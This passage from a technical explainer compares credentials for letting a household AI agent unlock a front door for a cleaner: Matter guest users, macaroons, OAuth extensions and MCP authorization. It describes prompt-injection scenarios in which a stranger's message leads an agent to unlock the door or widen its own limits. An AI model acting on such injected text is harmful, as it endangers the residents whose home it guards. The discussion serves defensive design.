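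| Credential | What it can limit | Who can copy it | Can a record show that the agent used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared door code | Hours at most, if the lock enforces them | Anyone who sees or hears it | No, if other people use the same code |
| Account login | Nothing | Anyone who learns the password | No, because the requests look like the resident's own |
| Guest user on the lock | Hours, dates, single use, and keypad or remote use, depending on the lock | Anyone who learns the guest's PIN | Yes, if the agent has its own entry |
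| Capability token | Any condition that the checking service can evaluate | Anyone who obtains the token, but the conditions also bind the copy | Yes, if the agent has its own token and the service logs it |

### Shared codes and logins

A shared door code is the easiest credential to set up. A plumber who is coming once needs no account, app or particular phone. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes the same advantage in web services, nearly all of which recognized users by bearer tokens, pieces of data that work for whoever presents them. Bearer tokens are simple to adopt and work for visitors who have never registered. The paper calls the usual kind "secrets that grant unconditional authority", and a door code without set hours fits that description.

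Anyone who sees a door code in a message can use it. If the agent and a cleaner share a code, the lock's history can't show which of them opened the door. Giving the agent its own code would solve this, but anyone who learned that code could still get in.

A login is just as easy to copy and gives access to far more. Birgisson and colleagues mention users who reluctantly gave up passwords so that LinkedIn could fill an address book or Mint could collect their financial data. A resident who shares a password can't limit what it gives access to, so the agent would be able to do everything the resident can. The resident would also have to rely on a record kept by the agent or the software around it to tell the agent's requests from their own, which is awkward if they want to check the agent's behaviour.

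A shared code is a reasonable choice when the lock restricts its hours and only one person has it, but a code limited this way is effectively a guest user.

### Guest users in the Matter standard

Matter is a standard that lets home devices from different makers work with the same apps and platforms. Version 1.3 of the specification defines ten types of lock user, which are listed in *DoorLock.UserType*, part of the documentation for a software implementation called matter.js. The lock itself enforces each type's limits. Six of the types are directly relevant to the errand.

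| User type | What the lock allows | Fit with the errand |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly schedule | Entry during hours that recur each week | Fits the cleaner's Tuesday window but doesn't count unlocks |
| Dated schedule | Entry within one specific period | Fits a visit that has moved to another day |
| Disposable | One opening, after which the lock disables the user | Two such users would give two unlocks, for one visit only |
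| Expiring | Entry for a set number of minutes after the first use | Starts when the cleaner arrives, so it can run past noon |
| Remote-only | Remote commands only, with a PIN that the keypad refuses | Fits the agent |
| Programming | Opening the door and managing users and schedules | Too broad for the agent |

The specification's example of a weekly user is a "cleaning worker". The resident could create a weekly user for Tuesdays from 10:00 to 12:00, and the lock would refuse that user's code at other times, as long as its clock was right.

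The expiring user looks similar but behaves quite differently. Suppose the resident sets it to 120 minutes and the cleaner first types the code at 11:45. The code then works until 13:45. (The lock has to keep the countdown going through a restart, so a power cut shouldn't extend it.)

The remote-only user suits an agent best, and its definition mentions unlocking by voice assistant as a use. Its PIN is sent with a remote command and does not work at the keypad, so if an agent disclosed it to a plumber, the plumber could not get in by typing it. A separate user entry for the agent also lets the lock record the agent's commands apart from the resident's.

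Each user has one type, and none of the ten types combines remote use with Tuesday hours and a limit of two openings. The resident could enforce the limit without relying on the agent to count by creating two disposable users for each visit, since the lock disables each one after one opening. But the definition of a disposable user doesn't include hours, so something would have to create the pair at 10:00 every Tuesday and delete any unused one at noon. An ordinary scheduled program could do this, so the agent wouldn't need permission to manage users.

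The remaining types include one for emergencies, which opens the door and sends a silent alarm, and one that the lock recognizes but never opens for.

A particular lock or app may not offer every user type in the standard. Google's *DoorLockTrait.UserTypeEnum*, a developer reference page, lists the same ten types, so an app built on Google's platform can at least refer to them. In *Matter Door Lock in SmartThings App*, an undated forum thread, one owner could find no option for setting schedules, and another reported that SmartThings' guest access didn't work with a newly bought Matter lock. A forum thread is weak evidence, and the app may have changed since. The standard has also been updated, and the Matter Handbook now points to version 1.6. A resident who wants a weekly or remote-only user should try creating one before relying on it.

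### Aliro and keys kept in a phone

A PIN remains easy to pass on, whatever type of user it belongs to. The Aliro standard replaces the PIN with a digital key in a phone or watch. The Connectivity Standards Alliance (2023), the industry group behind Matter, announced the project in November 2023, and its *Introducing Aliro 1.0* (2026) dates the first full specification to 26 February 2026.

Aliro uses public-key cryptography. In systems of this kind, the reader at the door sends the phone a new challenge each time. The phone signs it with a private key, and the reader checks the signature with the matching public key. Someone who recorded the exchange could not replay it, because the next challenge would be different. The phone can connect by a tap, by Bluetooth, or by Bluetooth combined with ultra-wideband radio for hands-free entry. Aliro also works without network coverage, such as in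 an underground car park.

Apple, Google and Samsung have committed to supporting Aliro in their phone wallets. When the alliance published the specification, certification was still to come. It expected fourteen companies to be the first to get certified, including the lock makers Allegion, Kwikset and Nuki. A lock already on an owner's door may not support the standard, even if its maker is on that list.

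Aliro does little for the agent itself, which has no phone to hold against the reader. It could help the cleaner, whose key would be harder to copy than a PIN. However, the alliance lists secure key sharing among the uses it wants to add in later phases, so version 1.0 has no standard way for the resident to give the cleaner a key. For now, that step depends on what each lock maker or wallet provides.

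### From access lists to capabilities

A guest user is an entry in an access list. The lock or its cloud service identifies the requester and looks up their permissions. A capability token needs no lookup because it contains the permission. Rajani, Garg and Rezk explain in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control attaches rights to a token representing the requester, whereas with capabilities "the authorization right is the token".

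*Early Capability Architectures* traces the word "capability" to a 1966 design by Dennis and Van Horn of MIT for a hypothetical operating system that would run several programs at once. Each computation in the design has its own list of capabilities. Each entry points to one object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies whether the computation may read it, write to it or run it as a program. The computation refers to an object by the entry's position in the list, so it can't name an object that isn't on the list. The entry also shows whether the computation owns the object. An owner can delete the object or decide which other computations may use it.

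Access lists and capabilities can record the same facts. Imagine a table with a row for each person and a column for each door, and a tick wherever that person may enter. An access list stores a column with the door, and a capability list stores a row with the person. It is tempting to conclude that the two are interchangeable, but Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this the "Equivalence Myth". (They also reject the belief that nobody can withdraw a capability.)

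Rajani and colleagues later proved that access control and capabilities differ. They gave one small programming language a set of rules for each. Under the access-control rules, a program may obtain a reference to an object it isn't allowed to change, and the system stops it only when it tries to write to that object. Under the capability rules, the program can't obtain the reference. The access-control rules allow every program step that the capability rules permit, plus some that they don't, such as storing that reference for later.

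For the household agent, this is the difference between having a garage tool that returns "permission denied" and having no garage tool at all. The garage stays shut either way, but an agent with the refused tool may keep trying it or look for a way around the refusal, and the tool will start working if someone later loosens the access list by mistake. If the agent has no garage capability, someone would first have to give it one.

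### Office doors delegated by phone

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested delegated door permissions for about a year with a system called Grey. Bauer, in *Smartphone-based Access Control*, describes a deployment in one university building with about 35 doors and more than 30 users. In Bauer's example, a student named Scott needs to get into Bauer's office to mark exams:

1. Scott's phone asks the door to open.
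2. The door asks for proof that Bauer authorizes it.
3. Scott's phone can't complete the proof and asks Bauer's phone for the missing part.
4. Bauer's phone supplies a digitally signed statement, for instance that Scott is a student, because Bauer already lets students in.
5. Scott's phone combines the statements into a full proof, and the door checks it.

Grey is not a pure capability system, because access depends on who made which statements. But it shares a useful feature with one: permission passes from one phone to another as signed data, so an administrator doesn't have to add Scott to a central list. Bauer adds in *Grey* that users could change their policy in response to an access attempt that would otherwise fail. An agent faces a similar situation when the cleaner is outside and the resident is elsewhere, but in Grey a person made the exception.

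*Lessons learned from the deployment of a smartphone-based access-control system* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2007) describes the everyday use of Grey in a trial with 19 participants, 15 of them faculty and graduate students in computer science and engineering. Three people trusted Grey enough to give away their keys, and five opened their offices almost entirely by phone. But several stopped using it actively after a single failure at a bad moment. Some also mistook a delay for a failure when the system was only waiting for a person to answer. A cleaner waiting for an agent to respond might well make the same mistake.

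Users complained that Grey was slow, although it took about as long as a key. They also used it to open the office door to visitors without getting up, which nobody had planned.

In a second study, eight people who controlled rooms described their ideal access rules, and the researchers compared 244 of these with what keys and Grey actually enforced. The ideal rules had seven levels, from free access to none, including access with a log entry, access with a notice to the owner, and access only after the owner approved it at the time. A metal key can't provide any of these three when the owner is elsewhere. In one lab, keys matched the owner's wishes for 20 of 29 people, were too permissive for four and too strict for five.

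*A user study of policy creation in a flexible access-control system* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2008) concluded that Grey carried out owners' wishes more accurately and securely than keys did. *Smart Phones* (Khasymski, 2009), a set of class slides about the study, lists 13 cases in which Grey was stricter than the owner wanted, about 5% of the rules. Three arose because Grey could not yet notify an owner. The slides also report that easy delegation did not make people careless. Policies were tighter under Grey than under keys, mainly because people with keys had hidden spares around the building.

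This is the best evidence here that ordinary delegation of access to real doors can work, but it has limits. Bauer gives the same total of 19,500 requests for both studies, although one had 19 users and the other 29. At the stated average of 12 requests a week for active users, 29 people would make about 18,100 requests in a year and 19 people only about 11,900, so the total probably belongs to the larger group. In his slides, Khasymski asks whether the study was set up to succeed, since it was unclear how the researchers derived the ideal policies. He also asks what happened to time limits, which are central to the cleaner's grant. Some users wanted to give access that the recipient could not pass on, and that restriction would matter more if the recipient were an agent.

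### How a macaroon adds conditions

Grey's signed proofs require more infrastructure than most web service operators want to run. Birgisson and colleagues proposed a lighter kind of token, the macaroon, named by analogy with web cookies. A macaroon is a bearer token with a list of conditions, called caveats. Anyone who holds one can add a condition and pass on the more restricted token without contacting the service that issued it. This attenuation makes the macaroon a practical form of capability.

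The construction relies on HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short value. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the right value for a message, and the value doesn't reveal the key. The service that will check the token starts with a root key *K*, which it keeps secret, and a public identifier for the grant. It computes the first signature from these two, and every later signature uses the one before it as the key:

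s₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, condition 1)

sₙ = HMAC(sₙ₋₁, condition *n*)

The macaroon contains the identifier, the conditions in plain text and only the last signature. Suppose the lock's service issues a macaroon to the resident's app for the errand, the app narrows it for the agent, and the agent narrows it again for a helper agent that will handle one visit.

| Who adds it | Text | New signature |
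|---|---|---|
| Lock service | grant 17 | s₀ = HMAC(*K*, "grant 17") |
| Resident's app | door = front | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "door = front") |
| Resident's app | action = unlock | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "action = unlock") |
| Resident's app | Tuesday, 10:00 to 12:00 | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "Tuesday, 10:00 to 12:00") |
| Resident's app | at most 2 unlocks per visit | s₄ = HMAC(s₃, "at most 2 unlocks per visit") |
| Agent | date = 8 December 2026 | s₅ = HMAC(s₄, "date = 8 December 2026") |

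The agent receives all the text down to the limit of two, along with s₄. To add the date, it computes s₅ using s₄ as the key. It then gives the helper the full text and s₅, but not s₄.

Suppose the helper wants to use the token a week later and deletes the date. The remaining text requires the signature s₄, but the helper has only s₅. Computing s₄ from s₅ would mean recovering an HMAC key from its output, which is infeasible. If the helper sends the shortened text with s₅ anyway, the service computes the chain from *K*, gets s₄, and rejects the mismatch. Changing "Tuesday" to "any day" fails in the same way, because it changes s₃ and every signature after it. Adding a condition such as "any time is fine" doesn't help, because all the conditions must hold.

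The date restricts the helper but not the agent, which still has s₄ and can use the undated version. Likewise, the resident's app keeps the strongest token. An added condition restricts only those who never had the token without that condition, so the resident has to keep the broad macaroon away from the agent.

To check a request, the service recomputes the signatures and tests each condition against the request. In the paper's procedure, every condition must match one that the service has found to be true. A service that doesn't recognize the condition "at most 2 unlocks per visit" should therefore refuse the request, which is inconvenient but safe.

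### Counting to two

The service that checks a macaroon can see the door, the action and the time in a single request, but not the number of earlier unlocks. Using a macaroon doesn't change it, so the copy that opened the door at 10:05 is identical to the copy presented again at 11:50. The service therefore has to keep a counter for grant 17 and start a new count at each visit.

Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* how such limits fail when several agents share one. In their example, a user authorizes the purchase of one item, and the agent passes the job to two others, each with permission to buy one. Neither exceeds its limit, but the user gets two items. The lock's service therefore has to count unlocks against the original grant. If the household agent derived two macaroons from its own and the service counted each copy separately, the cleaner's two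 unlocks would become four.

The service must also check the number of unlocks remaining and reserve one in a single indivisible step. Otherwise, two helpers asking at the same moment could both read "one left" and both open the door. Retries cause the opposite error. If a reply gets lost, the agent may repeat a request for an unlock that has already happened, and the cleaner's trip to the bins uses up the allowance. Zhou and Zhang propose an identifier that stays the same across attempts, so that the service can recognize a repeat. They warn that a language model may defeat this by changing its approach after a timeout, for example by trying another tool, so that the second attempt doesn't look like a repeat.

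### Conditions that need another party

The resident also wants the grant to apply only to the cleaner, and the lock's service can't tell who is at the door. Macaroons handle this with third-party caveats, which Birgisson and colleagues consider their main innovation. Such a condition requires fresh proof from another service. Suppose the cleaner works for a company that has its own staff login:

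1. The resident's app creates a new secret key, *r*.
2. It encrypts *r* for the cleaning company, together with the statement to check, such as "our cleaner for this address has signed in".
3. It encrypts *r* a second time, using the macaroon's current signature as the key, and adds both encrypted pieces to the macaroon as a condition.
4. On Tuesday, the cleaner signs in. The company's service opens its piece, confirms the statement and issues a second macaroon whose chain of signatures starts from *r*. This one can expire within minutes.
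5. The agent sends both macaroons to the lock's service, which recomputes the earlier signature, recovers *r* and checks the second chain.

The lock's service never deals with the cleaning company directly and doesn't have to learn the cleaner's name. The agent cryptographically binds the two macaroons together before sending them, so if it sends them to a fraudulent service by mistake, that service can't reuse the company's proof elsewhere.

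### What macaroons leave unsolved

A macaroon is still a bearer token, so anyone who copied the agent's version could open the front door during the Tuesday window, up to the limit. The resident can reduce this risk by adding a condition, such as requiring requests to come from a particular network address or, better, over a connection tied to a key that only the agent's computer holds.

Checking an HMAC-based macaroon requires the root key, and anyone with that key can forge any macaroon for the grant. A lock that works offline has to store the key. If the manufacturer's cloud does the checking instead, the agent can't open the lock when the connection is lost. The macaroons paper outlines a public-key version that avoids this problem but takes more computation.

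The biggest practical obstacle to using macaroons is adoption. Madden (2024), in *Macaroons*, lists the lack of a standard first among the reasons not to use them, and describes the most common software library as quirky and not widely liked. A household is therefore more likely to use macaroons through a broker than in the lock itself. The broker would check the macaroon and then open the door with an ordinary code or login that the agent never sees.

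Agent developers have started to use capability tokens. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that selects the permissions for a task by their meaning and issues them as macaroons. The cryptography guarantees that later agents can't widen those permissions, but not that the first selection was right. If a model chose "all doors" when the resident said "the front door", the macaroon would still grant access to all doors.

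### Do capabilities cure the confused deputy?

*Capability Myths Demolished* claims that capabilities provide much better support for avoiding confused-deputy problems, and this is true in Hardy's compiler example. A customer who wanted output in the billing file would have had to give the compiler a capability to write there, not just the file's name, and the customer had no such capability.

Rajani and colleagues examined the claim more generally, writing what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from confused-deputy attacks. They then proved that capabilities prevent many of these attacks but not all. Capabilities work when the attacker has to identify the target explicitly, as Tymshare's customer did, but can fail when the attacker's input only influences the deputy's choice among its own capabilities. The researchers also found restrictions under which capabilities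 prevent every such attack, but they make the programming language useless for almost all practical purposes.

A household agent is exposed to the attacks that remain. A stranger who writes "I'm outside" can persuade the agent to use the valid front-door token it already holds, without supplying a capability or naming a door. The comparison below assumes that the agent has the macaroon derived above and that the lock's service makes no further checks.

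| What a misled agent requests | With the resident's login | With the errand's macaroon |
|---|---|---|
| Open the garage | Succeeds | Refused |
| Create a permanent code | Succeeds | Refused |
| Unlock the front door at 3:00 on Sunday | Succeeds | Refused |
| Unlock the front door a third time in one visit | Succeeds | Refused, if the service keeps the count |
| Unlock the front door for a stranger at 10:40 on Tuesday | Succeeds | Succeeds |

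The first four rows are a good reason to use capability tokens. The last row describes the most natural attack on this household, and better cryptography on the agent's token would not prevent it.

Rajani and colleagues propose tracking where each value in a program came from, so the system can block a privileged action that an outsider has influenced. They prove that this works with fewer restrictions than capabilities need. But in the errand, a strict version would also block the honest cleaner, because the cleaner's message is outside input too.

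Zhou and Zhang distinguish between providing information for a decision and having the authority to make it. In their hypothetical workflow, the only valid answers to whether a confidential draft may leave the organization are "yes" and "no". Either answer is too short to contain hidden instructions, but a "yes" from someone with no right to approve is still harmful. A form on which the cleaner can choose only "arrived" has the same weakness if a stranger can fill it in.

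Hardy's example suggests making the person who asks for entry supply some of the authority. With the third-party caveat, the agent's macaroon doesn't work until someone signs in as the cleaner, so a stranger can't get in with a convincing message alone, though someone who steals the cleaner's login could. The caveat also keeps out a cleaner whose phone has a flat battery and a replacement who isn't registered yet, who are among the people the agent was supposed to help. The door would stay shut for them unless the resident personally decided to open it.

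For one front door and one cleaner, guest users are the most practical choice at present, if the lock and app support them. The cleaner gets a weekly user for ordinary Tuesdays, and the agent gets a remote-only user for exceptions. A broker keeps the remote-only user's PIN and enforces the time window and unlock limit that this user type lacks. Unlocks by both users must count toward one limit, because a cleaner who has typed the code twice could otherwise ask the agent for two more unlocks. Macaroons become worth the extra work when an agent passes jobs to other agents or arranges access to many doors, since each handover can then narrow the access granted without another request to the lock maker.

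## Issuing the grant through OAuth

A guest user gives the agent its own entry in the lock's records, and a broker can hold the PIN. The agent must still show the broker, or the lock maker's service, that the resident agreed to a particular grant. Most online services use OAuth for this, and MCP builds its authorization on it. How well OAuth suits a front door depends on how much of the errand an OAuth grant can describe, and on what happens when the agent works while the resident is away or passes part of the job to another agent.

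### From the consent screen to the door

An OAuth grant has four parties. In the errand, the resident owns the account, and the agent's software is the client, meaning the program that wants access. An authorization server asks the resident for consent and issues tokens. The lock service checks those tokens before it acts. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes the exchange for agents. If a lock service followed it, the grant would work roughly like this:

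1. The agent's software contacts the lock service without a token. The service refuses, and its reply identifies the authorization server and the permissions the request needs.
2. The software identifies itself to the authorization server, preferably with a web address where its developer publishes details of the application.
3. The software opens the server's consent page in the resident's browser. The resident signs in there, so the agent never learns the password, and approves the request.
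4. The server returns a code through the browser. If the reply names the server that sent it, the software must check that this is the server it contacted.
5. The software exchanges the code for a token. It also sends a secret that it created before opening the browser, so the code alone is useless to anyone who intercepts it.
6. On Tuesday, the software attaches the token to each request, and the lock service checks it.

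Each token is for one server. An MCP server must reject tokens meant for other services and must not pass on the tokens it receives. A server between the agent and the lock maker's cloud therefore needs a separate credential for the cloud. A resident could approve a narrow token for the agent without realizing that the server's credential controls the whole account.

MCP also makes authorization optional. Its OAuth rules cover connections over the web, but a server that runs as a local program and exchanges text directly with the agent's software should take its credentials from the settings it starts with. This exception allows credentials like the administrator's permanent token that Bhutani pasted into a settings file.

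### What "control locks" permits

In OAuth, a "scope" is only a text label whose meaning the service defines. If a lock service offers a scope meaning "control locks", a token with that scope could let the agent lock and unlock every door on the account, at any hour and any number of times. Depending on the service, it might also let the agent manage door codes.

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, explain that such labels work for simple requests, such as reading a profile, but can't express permission to transfer 45 euros to one particular merchant. Their standard, RFC 9396, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It replaces the label with structured data that states the details. The errand might look like this (an illustrative example, not a format that any lock service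 has defined):

```json
[
  {
    "type": "door_access",
    "identifier": "front-door",
    "actions": ["read_state", "lock"]
  },
  {
    "type": "door_access",
    "identifier": "front-door",
    "actions": ["unlock"],
    "visitor": "cleaner",
    "hours": {
      "day": "Tuesday",
      "from": "10:00",
      "to": "12:00",
      "time_zone": "America/New_York"
    },
    "max_unlocks_per_visit": 2
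  }
]
```

The standard supplies "type", "identifier" and "actions" as common fields, and each service defines the rest. The example has two entries because the Tuesday hours should restrict only unlocking. If the second entry covered locking as well as unlocking, the agent couldn't lock the door at 12:05 after the cleaner had left.

An authorization server must refuse a request that contains an unknown type or field. If the agent's software misspelled "max_unlocks_per_visit", the server would return an error instead of issuing a token without the limit.

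The server can also fill in details when it requests consent. In one of the standard's examples, an application requests access to bank accounts without specifying which ones, and the user selects them on the consent page. A lock service could similarly let the resident pick the front door from a list, so the agent wouldn't have to guess whether it was "Entrance 1" or "Entrance 2".

RFC 9396 leaves several things to the lock service:

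- The authorization server has to pass the approved details to the lock service, but the lock service has to apply them.
- The "visitor" field is only a label unless the service has some way of checking who is at the door.
- A request may contain both structured details and ordinary scope labels, and the server must combine them. A broad "control locks" label could therefore undo the careful limits beside it. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that each service use only one of the two forms.
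- The details usually travel through the user's browser, where someone could alter them. The software can prevent this by signing the request or by sending the details straight to the server.

Another difficulty is that each lock maker would define its own types. RFC 9396 has no standard way for software to discover how a service describes its types, so developers have to agree on them separately (Zehavi, 2026). Zehavi's draft, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, would let software look them up.

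MCP doesn't list RFC 9396 among the standards it builds on, so an agent that connects through MCP will normally have to use scope labels. To keep access narrow, the MCP specification recommends that the agent's software request only the labels that the server specifies for the operation. If the server specifies none, the software should request every label on the server's published list, so the request is narrow only if the server's operator has kept that list short.

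Permissions can also grow later. When a token lacks the labels a request needs, the server should reply with the missing ones, and the agent's software should then ask the resident for a new token that covers both the old labels and the new ones. If a misled agent tries to create a door code, the attempt fails, but the resident may then see a consent page for permission to create codes. A resident who carelessly approved it would give the agent that permission for future requests too.

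### Recording who acts for whom

An ordinary OAuth token may record which application requested it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes how a token can also record that one party is acting for another. It distinguishes delegation from impersonation. If the agent impersonates the resident, the lock service can't tell them apart, but if the resident delegates to the agent, the agent keeps its own identity and the token names both.

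To get a delegation token, the agent's software sends the authorization server two existing tokens, one representing the resident and one representing the agent. If it sends only the resident's token, the server can only issue a token that lets the agent impersonate the resident. The resident's token can specify who may act on the resident's behalf, so the server can reject requests from any other program.

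The agent can repeat the process when it passes a job on. If the household agent asks a helper agent to handle one visit, the helper's token could contain these names:

| Part of the token | Party | May the lock service use it to decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Resident | Yes |
| Current actor | Helper agent | Yes |
| Earlier actor | Household agent | No, it is only for the record |

Under the restriction on earlier actors, a lock service that follows the standard could not refuse the helper's request just because it no longer trusted the household agent. After an unwanted entry, the record would still show that the request had passed through the household agent.

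RFC 8693 also does not require the helper's token to be narrower than the household agent's. Whether it is narrower depends on the authorization server's policy, whereas a macaroon can only lose authority as it passes from one agent to the next. The two tokens are not automatically linked after the exchange, so cancelling the household agent's token may leave the helper's working.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that different kinds of OAuth token represent the acting party in different ways, and proposes a common format that would also include the party's type. Without a common format, two lock services might record the same agent differently, or not at all.

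### Binding a token to its holder

An ordinary OAuth token works for anyone who copies it. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, RFC 9449) describes a remedy. The agent's software creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps one private. When it asks for a token, it signs a short proof with the private key, and the authorization server binds the token to the matching public key.

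Every later request needs a new proof, with a signature that covers the time, a unique identifier, a hash of the token, the type of web request and the address it goes to. The lock service checks that the proof matches both the request and the token. Someone who steals only the token can't use it, because they can't produce the proof.

This would have helped with a token in a settings file if the private key was stored elsewhere. If the software saved both in the same folder, a thief who copied the folder could use the token. Some systems can store a key so that software can use it but not copy it.

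The binding doesn't help when the rightful holder makes the wrong request. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that malicious code running inside the client can sign proofs with the client's key, and they treat this as outside DPoP's purpose. DPoP can't stop prompt injection either, because the misled agent's own software signs the proof.

DPoP also has a gap, because its proof covers the main web address of a request but not the contents. If a lock service uses one address for all unlocking and names the door in the message, the proof doesn't specify the door. The encrypted connection that the standard requires still protects the message in transit. Giving each door its own address would include the door in what the agent's software signs.

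MCP's specification has clients send bearer tokens, and its list of standards includes neither DPoP nor token exchange. A developer could add them to a product, but a resident can't assume that an MCP connection supports them.

### Letting the parents in

People were working on delegated home access well before language models could use tools. *Use Cases for Authentication and Authorization in Constrained Environments* (Seitz, Gerdes and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical couple, Alice and Bob, who have invited Alice's parents to dinner but are stuck in traffic. Alice sets permissions that let her parents use their own phone to open the door and turn off the alarm that evening, but not to view the security cameras. The couple issue similarly restricted permissions to cleaners, repairmen and a nanny.

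Their requirements cover much of the invented errand. Owners want to give access at short notice, set it up remotely, limit it to certain hours and give different people different rights. They know little about security, so the defaults must be safe and the controls easy to use. When Alice and Bob sell the house, the new owners want every old permission to stop working.

The list doesn't include a maximum number of entries. Alice herself decides to let her parents in, and they operate the lock, whereas in the errand the agent takes over part of both roles.

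*Authentication and Authorization for Constrained Environments Using the OAuth 2.0 Framework (ACE-OAuth)*, by Seitz, Selander and colleagues, adapts OAuth for small devices. The framework, published as RFC 9200 in August 2022, combines OAuth with the Constrained Application Protocol, a lightweight counterpart to the protocol that web browsers use. A battery-powered lock may need such a framework because, as the network equipment maker Ericsson explains, older security protocols are often bulky and may use too much power for devices that have to run for years.

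In principle, ACE-OAuth would let the lock check a token itself, without relying on the maker's cloud for every decision. The lock could then have the same clock and revocation problems as the locks with offline keys and timed codes, so it would still need testing even with a better token format.

### From the resident's sentence to enforceable limits

Few residents will write structured data themselves. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model translate the resident's plain-language instruction into structured limits, which the resident then checks. The proposal also includes a way to identify the agent and prove who authorized it.

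Their framework extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, an addition to OAuth that lets a service confirm who a user is. It has three tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies the resident and is the same kind that people already use to sign in to websites.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and may describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token connects the two. It contains references to the other tokens, the limits of the grant and an expiry time, and may include an address where services can log what the agent does.

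The resident signs the delegation token, whereas in ordinary OAuth the authorization server issues the token after the resident agrees. A lock service could then verify that the request came from an AI agent, which person the agent acted for, and what that person had allowed.

South and colleagues distinguish between restricting tasks, such as "let the cleaner in", and restricting resources, such as the front-door lock. They recommend making resource limits the main safeguard because ordinary software can enforce them exactly. Plain-language instructions can still guide the agent, but the researchers consider them too unreliable to be a security rule by themselves.

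Suppose the resident writes, "Let our cleaner in at the front on Tuesday mornings, twice at most." The model has to interpret each part of this request.

| Resident's words | What the resident means | What the model might write |
|---|---|---|
| "our cleaner" | The present cleaner | The previous cleaner, who is still in the contacts |
| "at the front" | The front-door lock | Every lock labelled "front", including the front gate |
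| "Tuesday mornings" | 10:00 to 12:00, local time | Midnight to noon, or the right hours in the wrong time zone |
| "twice at most" | Two unlocks per visit | Two per day for each agent that has a token |

South and colleagues discuss several ways translation can fail. The resident may overlook a small error, and longer rules are harder to check. Hostile text may lead the model doing the translation to write broader limits than the resident wanted. Limits can also become outdated. If the resident fits a smart lock to the cellar next year, a rule covering "all doors except the garage" will apply to the cellar too. The resident also often depends on another company to enforce the rules.

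Hostile text is the most serious of these dangers for a door, because it could create a standing rule. The model should therefore do the translation in a separate session that contains only the resident's words and the list of devices, with no email or calendar entries. Ordinary software should also generate a plain summary of the finished rule for the resident to review, because the model could repeat its own mistake if it wrote the summary.

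The paper is a proposal and leaves to future work the question of how often models translate such sentences correctly. It also describes a privacy risk, because companies that provide sign-in services could see when and where the agent uses its tokens. For this errand, that might reveal that a cleaner comes on Tuesdays.

### Agents that work later and pass work on

Two papers from 2026 argue that OAuth can't meet the needs of autonomous agents. One of them, *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), makes three objections. A token's contents stay the same after the server issues it, even if circumstances change. Passing work through several agents requires several nested tokens. Agents can also come up with actions nobody listed in advance.

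*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviews about 80 sources and similarly concludes that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well but not longer chains. It also argues that OAuth's designers assumed a person at a browser, while agents may start other agents with nobody watching. In a survey it cites, 21.9% of organizations gave agents an independent identity, and 45.6% ran them on shared keys. Many organizations therefore don't yet use even the single-step delegation that OAuth handles well.

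The objection about absent users is only partly right. South and colleagues note that OAuth's designers specifically wanted access to continue after the user went offline. The resident has to be present to give consent, but not every Tuesday, because the software can receive a refresh token and use it to obtain new access tokens without asking again.

Tabata (2026) argues in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that agents don't need a fundamentally new system, because companies have run background tasks with OAuth for years and MCP's July revision clarifies how agents can use refresh tokens and request further permissions. But the six changes in the article concern finding the right authorization server, verifying its replies, identifying clients, keeping credentials with the server that issued them, and the two kinds of long-running access. None of them deals with a chain of agents, so that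 objection remains unanswered.

A lock has only a few operations, so a resident can list the ones an agent is permitted to perform. The objection about unlisted actions is therefore weak for a door, though an agent doing office work may combine tools in ways that nobody predicted.

A more practical concern is that a token's contents are fixed once it is issued. A token for "Tuesday, 10:00 to 12:00" works as long as the lock service checks those hours against the time of each request. It fails when circumstances change, for instance if the cleaner is away this week. Short lifetimes reduce the problem. One example in RFC 8693 uses a token that lasts 60 seconds, and the authorization server could check for a cancelled visit before issuing each new one, provided somebody has told it about the cancellation.

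Ibrahim and Li propose checking relationships at the time of each request. Their system keeps a graph of people, agents and resources, with a link for each delegation. A link may carry a condition, such as an expiry time of ten seconds or a requirement to use secure hardware. When an agent makes a request, the system looks for a valid path from the user to that agent and also checks the user's own rights. Ibrahim and Li prove that adding this layer preserves the existing access rules. They measured its speed on large artificial sets of permissions but didn't test it in people's homes.

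OAuth's single step is enough for one household agent and one cleaner. The objections are stronger when the agent hires a helper from another company, or when a hotel's booking agent asks a building's agent to admit a guest. RFC 8693 can record those handovers, but it doesn't guarantee that each one narrows the grant or that all the agents share one limit on unlocks.

### Published standards and unfinished work

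The IETF calls several of these documents "Proposed Standards", which means they have community consensus and the approval of its steering group. An individual draft has neither and may never become a standard. The table lists the status of each document.

| Work | What it could add to the errand | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.1 | The basic exchange that MCP uses | IETF draft, according to MCP's July 2026 specification |
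| RFC 9396, structured details | The door, hours and number of unlocks | Proposed Standard |
| RFC 8693, token exchange | A record of both resident and agent | Proposed Standard |
| RFC 9449, DPoP | Protection for a stolen token | Proposed Standard |
| RFC 9200, ACE-OAuth | OAuth on the lock itself | Proposed Standard |
| MCP authorization | A common way for agents to obtain tokens | Published in July 2026, optional |
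| Zehavi's draft | A way to look up a service's permission types | Individual draft, June 2026 |
| McGuinness's draft | Consistent names for acting agents | Individual draft; the April 2026 version expired on 1 November |
| South and colleagues' framework | An agent identity and a signed delegation | Research proposal |

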